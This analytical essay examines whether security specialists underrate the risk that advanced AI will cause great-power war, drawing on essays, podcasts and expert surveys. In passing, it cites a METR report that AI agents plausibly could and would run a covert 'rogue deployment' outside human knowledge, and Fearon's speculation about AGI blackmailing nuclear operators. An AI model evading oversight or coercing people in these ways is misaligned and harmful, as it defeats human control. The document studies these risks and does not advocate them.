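# Do security experts underrate technological shocks? The argument and the evidence

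## What is being claimed, and about whom

Some analysts of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) hold that specialists in war and international relations underestimate the risk of a great-power war, meaning direct, large-scale fighting between two or more of the strongest states, which today are chiefly the United States and China. On this view, the specialists judge the danger from past crises, such as those over Berlin, Cuba and the Taiwan Strait. Governments managed those crises, so the record looks reassuring. But neither side in those crises was close to building machines that could outperform the other side's scientists, commanders and hackers. The record would then be a poor guide to future crises, and estimates based on it would be too low.

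A mistake in either direction is harmful. If specialists do underrate the danger, governments that listen to them have little reason to prepare. If they do not, and others persuade a government that its rival is about to gain a permanent lead, that government may be more tempted to attack. A state that expects to be weaker later may prefer to fight now, which scholars call preventive war.

### The two groups

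AI-focused analysts are people who work mainly on advanced AI and draw conclusions from it about war and power. Much of their writing concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Security specialists are scholars, officials and analysts who study war, strategy, international relations or a particular region. In an analysis of expert opinion on Taiwan, the think tank Defense Priorities says such experts can draw on specialised knowledge, language skills and experience, among other things. None of these is knowledge of how fast computers improve, so an AI researcher might understandably suspect a blind spot.

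The groups overlap, however, and some of the sharpest complaints about the security establishment come from people who have worked in it. RAND, an American research organisation with a long history in nuclear strategy, now has a Geopolitics of AGI Initiative, whose donors include Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, prominent funders of work on AI risk. Together with Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, RAND commissioned *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays by political scientists and a researcher on AI policy. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026) is by a political scientist who trained in security studies at MIT and now studies AI at RAND. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) described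 a meeting on AGI that brought two members of Congress together with experts from RAND, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and other national security bodies.

### Who has made the argument

No single author makes the whole argument. A reader has to assemble it from several, and from different kinds of writing.

Beall (2025), in *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, comes closest to making this argument. Mark Beall, who once worked at the Pentagon, told an audience of technologists and policymakers that many people in Washington are unaware that AGI could come soon, or discount the possibility. He said its arrival would invalidate most of people's "load-bearing assumptions". He also saw a risk of large-scale conflict before then, because a state that feared permanent inferiority might strike first. He compared the failure he feared with Pearl Harbor and September 11, which he attributed to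 a lack of imagination rather than a lack of data. The speech doesn't explain how specialists reach their estimates, and it accuses Washington of failing to consider AGI rather than of relying on the wrong record.

Teddy Collins, who spent five years at the AI company DeepMind before joining the Biden White House, described officials who had considered AI's effects but, in his opinion, still thought too small. In July 2025, he said on *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, an episode of the technology and policy podcast ChinaTalk, that people in the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies would assure him they understood how much AI mattered, then name one well-defined process that it might speed up by 30% in the next 18 months. He called this "limited incrementalist thinking". His evidence is anecdotal, though first-hand, and it concerns what officials expected AI to do for their offices, not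 how likely they thought war was.

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) gives a reason why a good record might mislead. Great powers have often backed opposite sides in smaller wars without fighting each other, partly because they could deny their involvement and restrain the forces they supported. Autonomous weapons and shorter decision times make both harder, and synthetic media make it harder for leaders in a crisis to trust what they hear. On this account, AI weakens the existing restraints on escalation from small wars to great-power wars but adds no new way for them to escalate. This is a more modest claim than that AI has no historical precedent.

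In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) complain that international relations researchers who write about AI and war have concentrated overwhelmingly on narrow AI, meaning systems restricted to specific domains. They also object to treating a threat as improbable because it is hard to conceive of. Viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, but biological warfare still turned out to be a real risk.

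The kind of reasoning they all criticize is easy to find. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, ends with the thought that the lessons of past wars will still apply. Dumbacher (2025), in *The Path of Most Resistance*, expects AGI to follow the path of earlier innovations that do not work by physical force. On ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, called a surprise attack to stop a rival's AGI "pretty unprecedented" in military history. Weisiger and Horowitz also give reasons why past patterns should still hold, and a critic has to answer those reasons separately.

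### Base rates, discontinuities and structural breaks

The terms "base rate" and "discontinuity" recur in this dispute. A base rate is how often an event has happened in comparable past cases. If a mountain road has had a fatal crash in 4 of the last 40 years, the base rate is one year in ten. A discontinuity is a jump in a capability far above its earlier trend. It would be a discontinuity if the engine power of new cars grew about 2% a year and then doubled in a single year.

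The new power may or may not make crashes more frequent. If the bends still hold everybody to the same speed, one in ten remains a good estimate. If drivers use the new power on the straights, the process that produces crashes has changed, which is called a structural break, and past frequencies become misleading. A break can also happen without a jump, for example if traffic grows by a few cars a week until impatient drivers start to overtake on the bends. It can also be for the better, since a new guard rail would make the old figure wrong too.

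In the argument about war, the jump would be in AI and the break would be in the process that turns crises into wars. Anyone who says that AI makes the specialists' estimates too low needs a break that makes crises more likely to become wars. Estimates based on history also depend on which past cases a specialist counts, and they need not be reassuring. Crises between nuclear-armed states will give a reassuring figure, but cases of a rising power overtaking a leading one may give a grimmer one. Rendall and colleagues note that analysts since Thucydides have treated uneven growth as a cause of war.

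Progress can be fast without being a discontinuity if it follows a trend that was already steep. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, proposes several ways to tell the difference. One is to check whether simple models that predict performance from scale still work. Another is to look for AI systems that materially improve their own training without human oversight. Makrehchi finds no complete rupture in history, even in the case of nuclear weapons, because new norms and institutions eventually made each disruption governable. This offers little reassurance about war, since adjustment can take decades and a war could start in that time.

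### Arrival, effect and the risk of war

The argument conflates three kinds of judgement that are better kept separate. An arrival judgement is about whether and when a technology will exist and spread. An effect judgement is about what it will do to fighting and military power. A war-risk judgement is about whether it makes war more or less likely.

Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the US Navy, told ChinaTalk about an arrival error from the 1990s, when some military officials expected too much of technology too soon. Danzig wanted some troops to have the anthrax vaccine, but some members of the Joint Staff preferred to wait for a vaccine against all possible biological threats. The Nobel laureate Joshua Lederberg dismissed that idea as a fantasy, and no such vaccine exists today.

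Danzig's example of an effect error is the belief that nuclear weapons would let a country manage with weaker conventional forces. The weapons had arrived, and nobody doubted their power, but states found they still needed other means for lower-level conflicts.

One example of an error about the risk of war comes from Alfred Nobel, the inventor of dynamite. In the 1890s he told the peace campaigner Bertha von Suttner that his factories might end war sooner than her congresses, since nations would recoil once two armies could annihilate each other in a second. Explosives did become far more destructive, but the great powers still went to war in 1914. Such judgements are hard to score, because believers in nuclear deterrence might reply that Nobel was merely early.

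Opinions on when AGI will arrive still differ by decades, even within the volume of essays by Kreps and colleagues. Sarah Kreps assumes it is 15 to 30 years away, while Miles Brundage predicts AGI for work done on computers by the end of 2027. The technology has meanwhile moved fast. METR, an independent evaluator, concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that from March to June, AI agents inside the leading companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without people's knowledge. In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues wrote that the early stages of a self-reinforcing cycle, in which AI helps to build better AI, were arguably already visible, because coding agents play a crucial role in AI engineering. Even if they are right, this would not yet meet Makrehchi's test for a discontinuity, which requires self-improvement without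 human oversight.

None of this settles the other two judgements, because they depend on different things. The technology's arrival depends on computing power, money and engineering, which people in AI laboratories see before anyone else. Its effect depends on whether armies adopt it, how quickly factories can replace losses, and how the enemy responds. Horowitz warned on ChinaTalk against mistaking a technical breakthrough for adoption by a government. The risk of war also depends on what leaders believe and what alternatives they have to fighting. Weisiger acknowledges the limits of his competence by declining to say how likely AGI is and arguing only about what would follow.

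Someone can be certain that AGI is coming and still doubt that it will make war more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that AGI has an 80% chance of arriving in some period, a 50% chance of transforming military power if it arrives, and a 50% chance of making war more likely if it transforms military power. The chance of all three is 20%. Someone who then learns for certain that AGI will arrive in that period should raise this estimate only to 25%.

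This sum leaves out the fear of a technology, which can have consequences before the technology exists. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about AGI, whether or not they are right. A state might attack to stop a breakthrough that was never going to come. But Rendall and colleagues point out that policymakers who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction have less reason to start a preventive war over it. This is awkward for Beall, who complains that Washington discounts AGI and also warns of war on the way to it. As long as governments make this mistake, such a war may be less likely. The danger he describes begins when they change their minds, perhaps late and in a hurry.

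### What would count against the claim

Cases in which specialists saw a shock coming would weaken the claim. Chorev and Predd (2025) write in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* that policymakers could foresee many of the forces behind September 11, the Arab uprisings and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but mostly failed to plan for the most challenging forms these events might take. None of these three surprises was a technological shock. If the same pattern holds for technology, the problem is more poor preparation than poor foresight, and better forecasts alone would not fix it.

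Cases in which specialists expected too much of a technology would also count as evidence. Weisiger recalls the fear that cyberattacks could disable an entire society. No cyberattack has done so, even in Ukraine, where Russia had every incentive to use its full capabilities. If specialists overrate some technologies and underrate others, their errors may be large but not consistently in one direction, and simply raising their estimates of war risk would not correct them.

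It is also unclear how much specialists have ignored AI. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University, describes strategists and foreign-policy experts who until recently laughed at AI futurists, but adds that several years ago few people even in Silicon Valley took the security threat seriously. The disbelief was therefore not limited to one profession, and it has since faded. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war* is a security commentary on the possibility that AI may make war more likely. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* is scornful of apocalyptic talk about AGI, but treats worries about AI and national security as widely shared among defense intellectuals.

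Beall told his audience that colleagues at RAND shared his view of the potential for conflict. *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*, an article by four RAND researchers summarised in a RAND newsletter, examines the pathways to war and concludes that they are unlikely to lead to one. The researchers may be wrong, but they did not overlook these pathways, so a critic would have to show where their judgement of AI's effects or of the risk of war fails.

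Evidence that a technological shock left the chance of war unchanged would also count, but it is the hardest to get, because great-power wars are so rare that a change in their rate can stay hidden for a long time. Suppose the yearly chance of a fatal crash on the mountain road doubles from 10% to 20%. The probability of five years without a crash would be about 33%, compared with 59% at the old rate, so five such years would be less than twice as likely if nothing had changed. Rarer events take far longer to provide similar evidence. If a new weapon raised the yearly chance of great-power war from 1% to 2%, fifty years of peace would still have a probability of 36%, compared with 61% if the weapon had made no difference.

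## The published exchange between AI-focused analysts and security scholars

Great-power wars are too rare to settle the dispute quickly by counting them, so the two groups have mostly argued about how advanced AI would work in war. The AI-focused analysts argue that AI will soon help to build better AI, making progress extremely fast. They expect a country with even a small lead to then gain a decisive military advantage, large enough to threaten the nuclear weapons that protect its rival from attack. The rival, seeing this coming, would have a motive to strike first. Security scholars have objected to every step of this argument, but some objections matter less than others. Showing that AI could never disarm a nuclear state, for example, would not rule out war, because a rival that believed otherwise might still attack.

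### Fast progress and a decisive lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at OpenAI, made the boldest version of the case in June 2024, in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his long essay *Situational Awareness*. He imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers, all smarter than the best humans, doing military research day and night. He expects this superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to produce a century of military progress in less than ten years. An army that went through the twentieth century at that speed would replace its horses with tanks within a couple of years and have nuclear missiles a couple of years later. He thinks a lead of one to three years, or possibly only months, could be decisive.

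In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage explains why he expects AI to advance so quickly. Researchers have learned that large amounts of computing power and data work better than hand-coded human knowledge. They now also train AI by trial and error, which he thinks could take it well beyond human ability in any field where it can get feedback on its results.

In *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, defence officials wonder whether a six-month lead in AI could leave an opponent "blind and defenseless" against cyberattacks. Jon Lindsay, who quotes it in his essay for Perry World House, puts the chance of AGI appearing in 2027, 2030 or 2041 at approximately zero. He argues that computers cannot supply the judgement that war demands because they do not care about anything. This is a very demanding standard. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard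 National Security Problems*, asked US senators what the government would do if a company announced a model equal to a million top programmers. Such a model could upset the balance between cyberattack and defence even if it cared about nothing. Rendall and colleagues also note that estimates of the time until AGI arrives have fallen quickly, and that a few researchers think it is already here.

Most of the security scholars avoid the question of how far and how fast AI will advance. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, words his chapter for Kreps and colleagues to cover everything from today's AI to superintelligence. In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Jacob Stokes assumes for the sake of argument that AGI exists or is imminent. The scholars disagree with Aschenbrenner about what a lead in AI would be worth.

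Aschenbrenner's main evidence on this is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and had dug in, but an American-led coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead destroyed it in a ground war of 100 hours. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, against 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqi dead and more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks. The war shows what better weapons can do once an army has them, but the coalition had already built its weapons and trained with them. A country with capable new AI would still have to do both.

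Stokes's central objection is that having AGI "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance", because a state would have to apply it to particular tasks more cheaply than by other means, and sometimes this might not work at all. Fearon describes the obstacle in more detail. Even if AGI designed a brilliant drone swarm, people would still have to set up factories and make thousands of small decisions about production, training and tactics. These people want different things and know things that others do not, and intelligence alone does not coordinate them.

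Weisiger adds that battle uses up equipment. Any system that gives one side an edge becomes the obvious target for the other, so an army could exploit AGI only as fast as its factories replaced the losses. He expects AGI to widen the gap between modern armies and those unprepared for modern war, such as Iraq's when the United States invaded in 2003. He thinks the gain would be smaller against an advanced army without AGI.

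Aschenbrenner anticipates part of this. He expects robots to take over all labour, including building more robots, so that output would multiply along with ideas. That would make up for the losses, and it might also ease Fearon's problem, because there would be fewer people to persuade. But Stokes and Weisiger doubt that a lead in AI would quickly become a lead in fielded weapons, and Aschenbrenner replies with a further prediction about AI, which assumes the effect he needs to show.

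Richard Danzig, the former Navy Secretary, agrees with parts of both cases. He told ChinaTalk that AI might bring changes as deep as Europe's passage from feudalism to capitalism, in perhaps less than a decade instead of two centuries. He accuses the security establishment of favouring the present, with commanders focusing on today's munitions and readiness and leaving new technology to a distant future, although AI requires decisions every few months or years. He says they also tend to use new technology for old tasks, as his law firm did when it adopted IBM's personal computer as a word processor. Private companies that fail to adapt go out of business, but the Navy faces no such pressure from new competitors. In his view, the Pentagon has already been alerted to AI's importance and now needs to act.

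This supports Aschenbrenner's argument less than it may seem to. Danzig rejects the idea that AGI will come like the Messiah and sweep everything away, and he thinks officials use that idea as an excuse to wait. He sees an advantage in being first to use AI for cyber defence and attack, but he calls it perishable. And if armed forces absorb technology slowly, the leader in AI will be slow to benefit from its lead. Danzig compared this problem to giving a feast to a man whose jaw is wired shut, in an interview with Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), of OpenAI, who spoke to security leaders for their paper *AI and International Security*.

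But the same slowness is a problem for the sceptics, because Fearon's argument about nuclear weapons relies on countermeasures that these slow institutions would have to take.

### Could AI disarm a nuclear state?

A nuclear power has a secure second strike if it can absorb an attack and still retaliate with nuclear weapons. Fearon thinks even many defence experts misunderstand why this matters. Nuclear weapons are enormously destructive, but they were revolutionary because they let a state devastate an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy. Before 1945, such a country would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless it had a strong ally. Today its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade, although the United States has thousands more.

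Fearon compares intense conflicts between great powers before the nuclear age to wrestling matches, decided by size, strength and skill, and says those between nuclear powers are more like auctions. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the weaker side may win if it cares more about what is at stake. On this view, AGI could make a country vastly richer and better armed without enabling it to conquer a nuclear rival. War could still happen, because each bid raises the risk of it.

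To change this, AGI would have to enable either a strike that destroyed a rival's nuclear forces or a nearly perfect defence against them. Aschenbrenner expects both. He writes that better sensors would find "even the quietest current nuclear submarines", mouse-sized drones would sabotage nuclear forces, and robot factories would produce thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, also argues that a large lead in AI could let one nuclear power disarm another. In a companion post, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, he explains that the attacker would have to destroy almost all of the enemy's missile silos, mobile launchers and nuclear-armed submarines. He thinks AI-assisted research could make this practical.

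Fearon replies to claims of this kind with an imaginary exchange. If AGI could hack into a rival's nuclear command system, the rival would disconnect the system from outside networks (air-gapping). Fearon admits that he has no answer if AGI gets round this by brainwashing or blackmailing the people who run the system, but he doubts that nuclear weapons would then be among the five worst problems. If AGI built a perfect missile shield, the rival could smuggle small nuclear bombs into the shielded country, as criminals smuggle drugs, and leave them there. To the suggestion that AGI could detect all the smuggling, he replies, "That would really be something".

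He calls this AGI Calvinball, after a game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go along. He argues that if an author may give AGI any power that physics permits, no policy can be safe, and the only rational course would be to destroy all work on AI everywhere at once. Racing for such powers would make little sense, since people could not trust even their own government with them. This is a fair criticism of Aschenbrenner, who ends his list of threats with unknown science that might switch off all nuclear weapons remotely. Lindsay makes a similar complaint less carefully. He points out that a book on AI by Henry Kissinger and others predicts order and chaos at once, and that anything follows from a contradiction, but contradictions in that book do not refute a specific claim about submarines.

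Fearon also argues that there are limits to what any intelligence could predict. If a general privately tosses a coin to choose a direction of attack, AGI cannot know the result before the order goes out. Nor can it predict events that depend on a vast number of details it cannot observe. A disarming strike is such an event, because thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to perform as intended, and nobody could rehearse it under real conditions. An attacker with a superb plan might still not know how likely it was to succeed.

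A hypothetical example shows how demanding this is. If a rival has 300 nuclear launchers and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying them all is about 5%. At 99.9%, it is still only 74%. These calculations assume that the outcome for each launcher is independent of the others. They would not apply to a single hack that disabled every launcher, so a great deal depends on the air gap. Fearon thinks the effects of such a hack would probably be temporary, and that the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the rival recovered.

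Missile defence has the same problem. Aschenbrenner cites Iran's 2024 attack on Israel, in which the defenders intercepted "99%" of 300 missiles. Israel could bear hits from the remaining three conventional missiles, but three nuclear missiles could destroy three cities. Fearon cannot rule out a leader who would attack despite that risk, and he notes that strategists have worried about such leaders since the nuclear age began.

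Much then depends on timing. Aschenbrenner compares future sensors with today's submarines, as if the other side would do nothing in the meantime. Fearon argues that the other side could adapt by building decoys, keeping bombers in the air, or hiding weapons on the seabed. Russia is already developing a very long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because of American missile defences. A colleague of Fearon's suggested that the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where no enemy could hunt them. A country could do most of this without AGI.

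A government could not put countermeasures in place overnight, though. Pruet and colleagues consider a scenario in which AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast from 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century's worth of progress, before the last of the US Navy's twelve planned missile submarines had gone on its first deployment. They offer this as an illustration, not a forecast. It exposes the weak point in Fearon's case, because governments might have to start on countermeasures before they were sure they needed them. Fearon himself expects the scramble to restore a secure second strike to be dangerous as well as expensive. However, the attacker would also need time to build and test its new weapons, and would have the harder task.

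Opinion on this does not divide neatly between the two groups, since people can take superintelligence seriously and still find Fearon's conclusion convincing. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy institute IAPS, includes nuclear deterrence among the reasons to doubt that superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage. Tiny drones might block many missile launches, but dozens of warheads could remain. Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation much concerned with AI risk, summarised an interview with Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and a former White House official. They thought AI could improve targeting, but that physics and countermeasures would limit the gains.

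### Answers to Fearon

Rendall and colleagues respond to Fearon by name, complaining that he discounts superintelligence because it is hard to conceive of. This is only partly fair. He does doubt that anyone can usefully define superintelligence, but he then asks what it could not do, and even a mind very unlike ours could not work out the result of a private coin toss. He also says that he has no considered view on whether AI could itself become a threat, which is their main worry.

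They also suggest that people who speculate about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them, who would not have thought of rifles. *Strong Artificial Intelligence* similarly urges the military profession to frame the dangers of AGI differently from those of nuclear or chemical weapons. But the gorilla comparison weakens Aschenbrenner's list of sensors, drones and interceptors as much as it weakens Fearon's doubts, and it does not support a high estimate of the danger.

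Their stronger reply, which does not dispute his engineering claims, is that even unjustified fears of a disarming strike might make states quick to fire in a crisis. Fearon largely agrees. He thinks a premeditated nuclear attack is unlikely and sees more danger in a tense confrontation where each side fears the other will strike first.

He also allows that AGI could lead to great-power war without a disarming strike, by helping a state to take territory that its nuclear-armed opponent does not consider vital. His example is a Chinese attempt to disable American forces in the early stages of an attack on Taiwan. On balance he suspects that AGI would favour defenders, since attackers have to cross open ground under better-aimed fire. Both sides might also hesitate to begin if each suspected that the other had hacked its weapons. He describes these as guesses, and someone could accept everything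 he writes about nuclear retaliation and still think that AGI would make a war over Taiwan more likely.

### Attacking because of a belief

Brundage gives fear as the reason to expect a first strike. If a state believed its rival would soon be able to neutralise its nuclear weapons, he argues, it could feel an overwhelming need to attack first, even on incomplete information. He calls this preemptive war, though most scholars would call it preventive because the threat is still in the future. During the Cold War, governments had years to develop doctrines and habits of consultation that made nuclear weapons less dangerous. He thinks AI could change the situation within weeks or months.

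Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang built a strategy on the same fear in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). As Pruet and colleagues summarise it, a state that might dominate the others, or lose control of its own AI, would pose a threat so unacceptable that the world would need a new security regime. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose a regime of mutual sabotage, in which a state that bids for dominance can expect its rivals to disable its AI projects. They hope this prospect will deter such bids. The regime would also make attacks on AI projects an ordinary instrument of policy, and someone would have to judge correctly when a project has become a bid for dominance.

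Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, agrees that a preventive attack is the most likely way for an AI race to lead to war. For that to happen, AI would have to give leaders a motive for using force, and they would have to decide that force was worth the risk. Since both depend on what leaders believe, Aschenbrenner could be wrong about disarming strikes and still help to bring about a war by convincing leaders that he was right. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly argues that the way he presents AI as a matter of national security makes the dangerous world he describes more likely.

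Weisiger thinks that military AI will destabilise politics only if leaders accept exaggerated claims about what it can do. Leaders may accept those claims even if he is right about AGI, so specialists can misjudge the risk of war if they consider only AGI's actual effects.

A state with a motive to attack may still not do so. Rendall and colleagues, citing work by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash at RAND, find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something apparently harmless. If nuclear weapons survive AGI, as Fearon expects, they would also help to protect a country's data centres. But Rendall and colleagues think a state might risk nuclear war, as the United States did over Cuba in 1962, especially if a rival's AI was visibly improving itself. They also see a gap in Aschenbrenner's plan for a long American lead. He seems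 to assume that the United States could reach superintelligence without China launching a preventive war, although by his own account China would have everything to lose.

Mueller points out that a preventive attack could take the form of hacking, sabotage or the assassination of researchers rather than open war, and that the victim might have trouble proving who was responsible. He also warns against assuming that China would want to attack. It might prefer to let the Americans get to AGI first, steal what they had learned, and make better use of it. Stokes recommends that the United States prepare to do the same if China wins, and that it hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. He doubts that AGI would bring automatic dominance, but he accepts that the race could make military conflict more likely.

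Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous time will be before AGI arrives, when neither side knows how far the other has got. She compares it to 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. AI progress is harder to observe than missiles because it lies in code, data and private computing clusters. She therefore prefers a fast, visible race to a slow, secretive one. If Brundage's forecast for 2027 is right, the dangerous period has already begun.

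Kreps also expects AGI, once it exists, to calm crises by showing leaders how a rival might interpret their actions. Here a security scholar is crediting AGI with a convenient power. Fearon's limits on prediction apply to her claim as much as to Aschenbrenner's, because nobody could easily check whether AGI's forecasts of a nuclear crisis were accurate. She also assumes that governments will be able to see roughly how far their rivals have got. The volume's editors ask whether competition would allow this.

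### Flash wars and the evidence of past wars

These scholars mostly argue from the obstacles an attacker would face. The AI-focused complaint would be justified if they were only projecting a peaceful record into the future. Fearon's argument depends on how a state can deliver a nuclear weapon and on what an attacker cannot know. Weisiger's depends on enemies learning to be unpredictable, since even a genius cannot reliably beat someone who plays rock-paper-scissors at random. He discusses the German victory over France in 1940, which would have turned into a disaster for Germany if the French and British generals had understood the plan sooner and sent forces to the Ardennes. He argues that AGI might have found the best gamble available, but that it could still have failed.

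The security scholars do draw on the past. Fearon infers from nuclear history that states respond when a rival threatens their arsenals. He also explains why and how they respond, so a critic can ask whether AI would prevent that response, for example by leaving states too little time. A critic could not examine this with only a count of past crises.

Mueller comes closest to the reasoning that the critics object to. He presumes that wars do not start by accident, because the historical evidence for this is strong. Brundage directly challenges this presumption with the idea of a "flash war," in which automated systems on two sides react to each other so quickly that the fighting gets out of hand before any leader understands what is happening. He models this on the stock market's flash crash of 2010. Such a war would be a structural break, because leaders in past crises had at least a little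 time to talk and to choose, and we cannot infer from the record what would happen if they had none.

However, Brundage cannot cite an actual flash war, and armed forces would first have to give machines the authority to escalate. Mueller thinks that AI seizing control of weapons and starting wars is unlikely in the near term, and avoidable. This reasonably answers fears of rebellious machines, but it does not address officers who delegate decisions to machines for fear of being too slow. Brundage expects officers to do so because the disadvantage of being more cautious than a rival would become intolerable.

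This is a forecast about institutions, where AI-focused writers have no obvious advantage. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach reviewed the dated forecasts in *Situational Awareness* and found them more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions. He was judging a single author after a short time, but Aschenbrenner's claims about war depend on political choices at least as much as on computing power.

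## Surveys of what foreign-policy and China specialists expect from AI

The scholars who answered Aschenbrenner and Brundage had chosen to write about AGI, so their essays can't show whether security specialists in general overlook it. Surveys reach many more people. Four think tanks surveyed foreign-policy and security specialists between November 2025 and July 2026, and three of the four surveys included AI. Two of those three asked whether AI would increase the danger of conflict between great powers. Respondents tended to think it would, but none of the surveys measured by how much.

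### A China survey without AI

In December 2025, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, surveyed 79 former US officials and China experts, most of whom had over 20 years of experience and knew Mandarin. Lin, Hart and colleagues (2026) report in *Surveying the Experts* that 41% thought the risk of a US-China military conflict over Taiwan in the next three years was higher than it had been a year earlier, 24% thought it was lower, and the rest saw no change.

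None of the 17 questions was about AI. Two were about China's hold on rare earths, a group of minerals that many industries need, and one was about whether Xi Jinping's purges of his generals would keep China from using force. An AI-focused analyst could cite this as a strong example of the blind spot. But the people who wrote the questionnaire chose its subjects, and some respondents may have had AI in mind when they judged the risk over Taiwan. Leaving AI out of a question about the next three years is reasonable if AGI is a decade away, but much less so if Brundage's forecast of 2027 is right.

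The answers show only which way opinion had moved. A respondent whose estimate had risen from 1% to 2% would have given the same answer as one whose estimate had risen from 20% to 40%.

### AI in military systems

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank and membership organisation, collected 362 survey responses from its members and from foreign-policy institutes around the world between 30 April and 16 June 2026. Its questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, asked whether "AI integration into military systems" would make great-power conflict more or less likely by 2035, on a five-point scale from "much less likely" to "much more likely". Respondents thought it would make conflict more likely, according to Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*. The dangers included losing control of autonomous systems, faster cyberattacks,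 and rushed decisions that lead to miscalculation.

These are close to the four sources of escalation that CFR had asked respondents to rank in a separate question: autonomous weapons without adequate human control, faster intelligence and cyberattacks, misread signals in a crisis, and competitive pressure to deploy AI recklessly. The list left out preventive war, the route that Mueller considers most likely. The survey therefore shows that respondents worried about armed forces mishandling AI, but not whether they also feared a preventive attack.

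The result also rests on fewer than 362 people, because 119 of them stopped before the section on war. Of the 232 who gave their profession, 28% (about 65 people) worked in international relations or security studies, and 17% worked in AI or computer science research.

CFR asked respondents to rate their own knowledge from one to five. On the technical side of AI, 39% gave themselves a four or a five, compared with 73% on international relations. This fits the suspicion that foreign-policy specialists understand politics better than computers, and the AI researchers in the sample probably raised the 39% figure. Still, if respondents judged themselves fairly, 39% is too high to suggest general ignorance of the technology.

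The experts disagreed sharply about who would be able to build the most advanced AI in 2035. About 46% expected this ability to stay with two or three actors, while 54% expected it to spread to dozens of states and other groups. Only 10% chose a point near the middle of the scale. In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal suggest that the two camps have incompatible views of how AI will develop. If progress continues to come from more data and computing power, the best systems will remain too expensive for most actors. New algorithms or chips could make such systems small and cheap.

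Of the respondents aged 35 to 49, 61% expected concentration, compared with 53% of those aged 50 to 64 and 32% of those aged 65 or older. Each of the two younger groups had about 65 people, so the gap between them could easily be chance, but the gap between the youngest and oldest groups is probably real.

The disagreement matters for the argument about war because a decisive lead of the kind Aschenbrenner describes is much easier to imagine with two or three actors at the frontier than with dozens. The older respondents tended to expect advanced AI to spread widely, and on that view his scenario is less plausible. They may be wrong, but this is a different view from expecting AI to progress slowly.

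### When specialists expect AGI

The Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, surveyed 447 strategists and foresight practitioners in November and December 2025. *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) reports that 58% expected the world to have AGI by 2036. The survey defined AGI strictly, as an AI system that matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities "across any task".

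A more specialised group expected AGI sooner. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank that works on the security risks of new technology, surveyed 111 American national security practitioners between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of these, 87% worked or had worked for the US government. Their median best guess for when AGI would arrive was 2032, and 80% expected it by 2035 (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026, *AI and the Future of National Security*).

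In written comments, these practitioners agreed almost unanimously that their own profession underestimates the pace of AI, which is also Beall's complaint. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one wrote. A few thought the profession both underestimates and overestimates AI. One said that leaders overestimate what AI can do now and in the near future, and underestimate how hard it is to build AI into military equipment. That view is closer to what Fearon and Stokes argue.

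The comments are less surprising given who took the survey. The researchers recruited through professional networks, and more than 93% of respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. The Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely, also supported the survey. Respondents were therefore in a good position to describe their less interested colleagues, but their own forecasts are weak evidence of what those colleagues believe.

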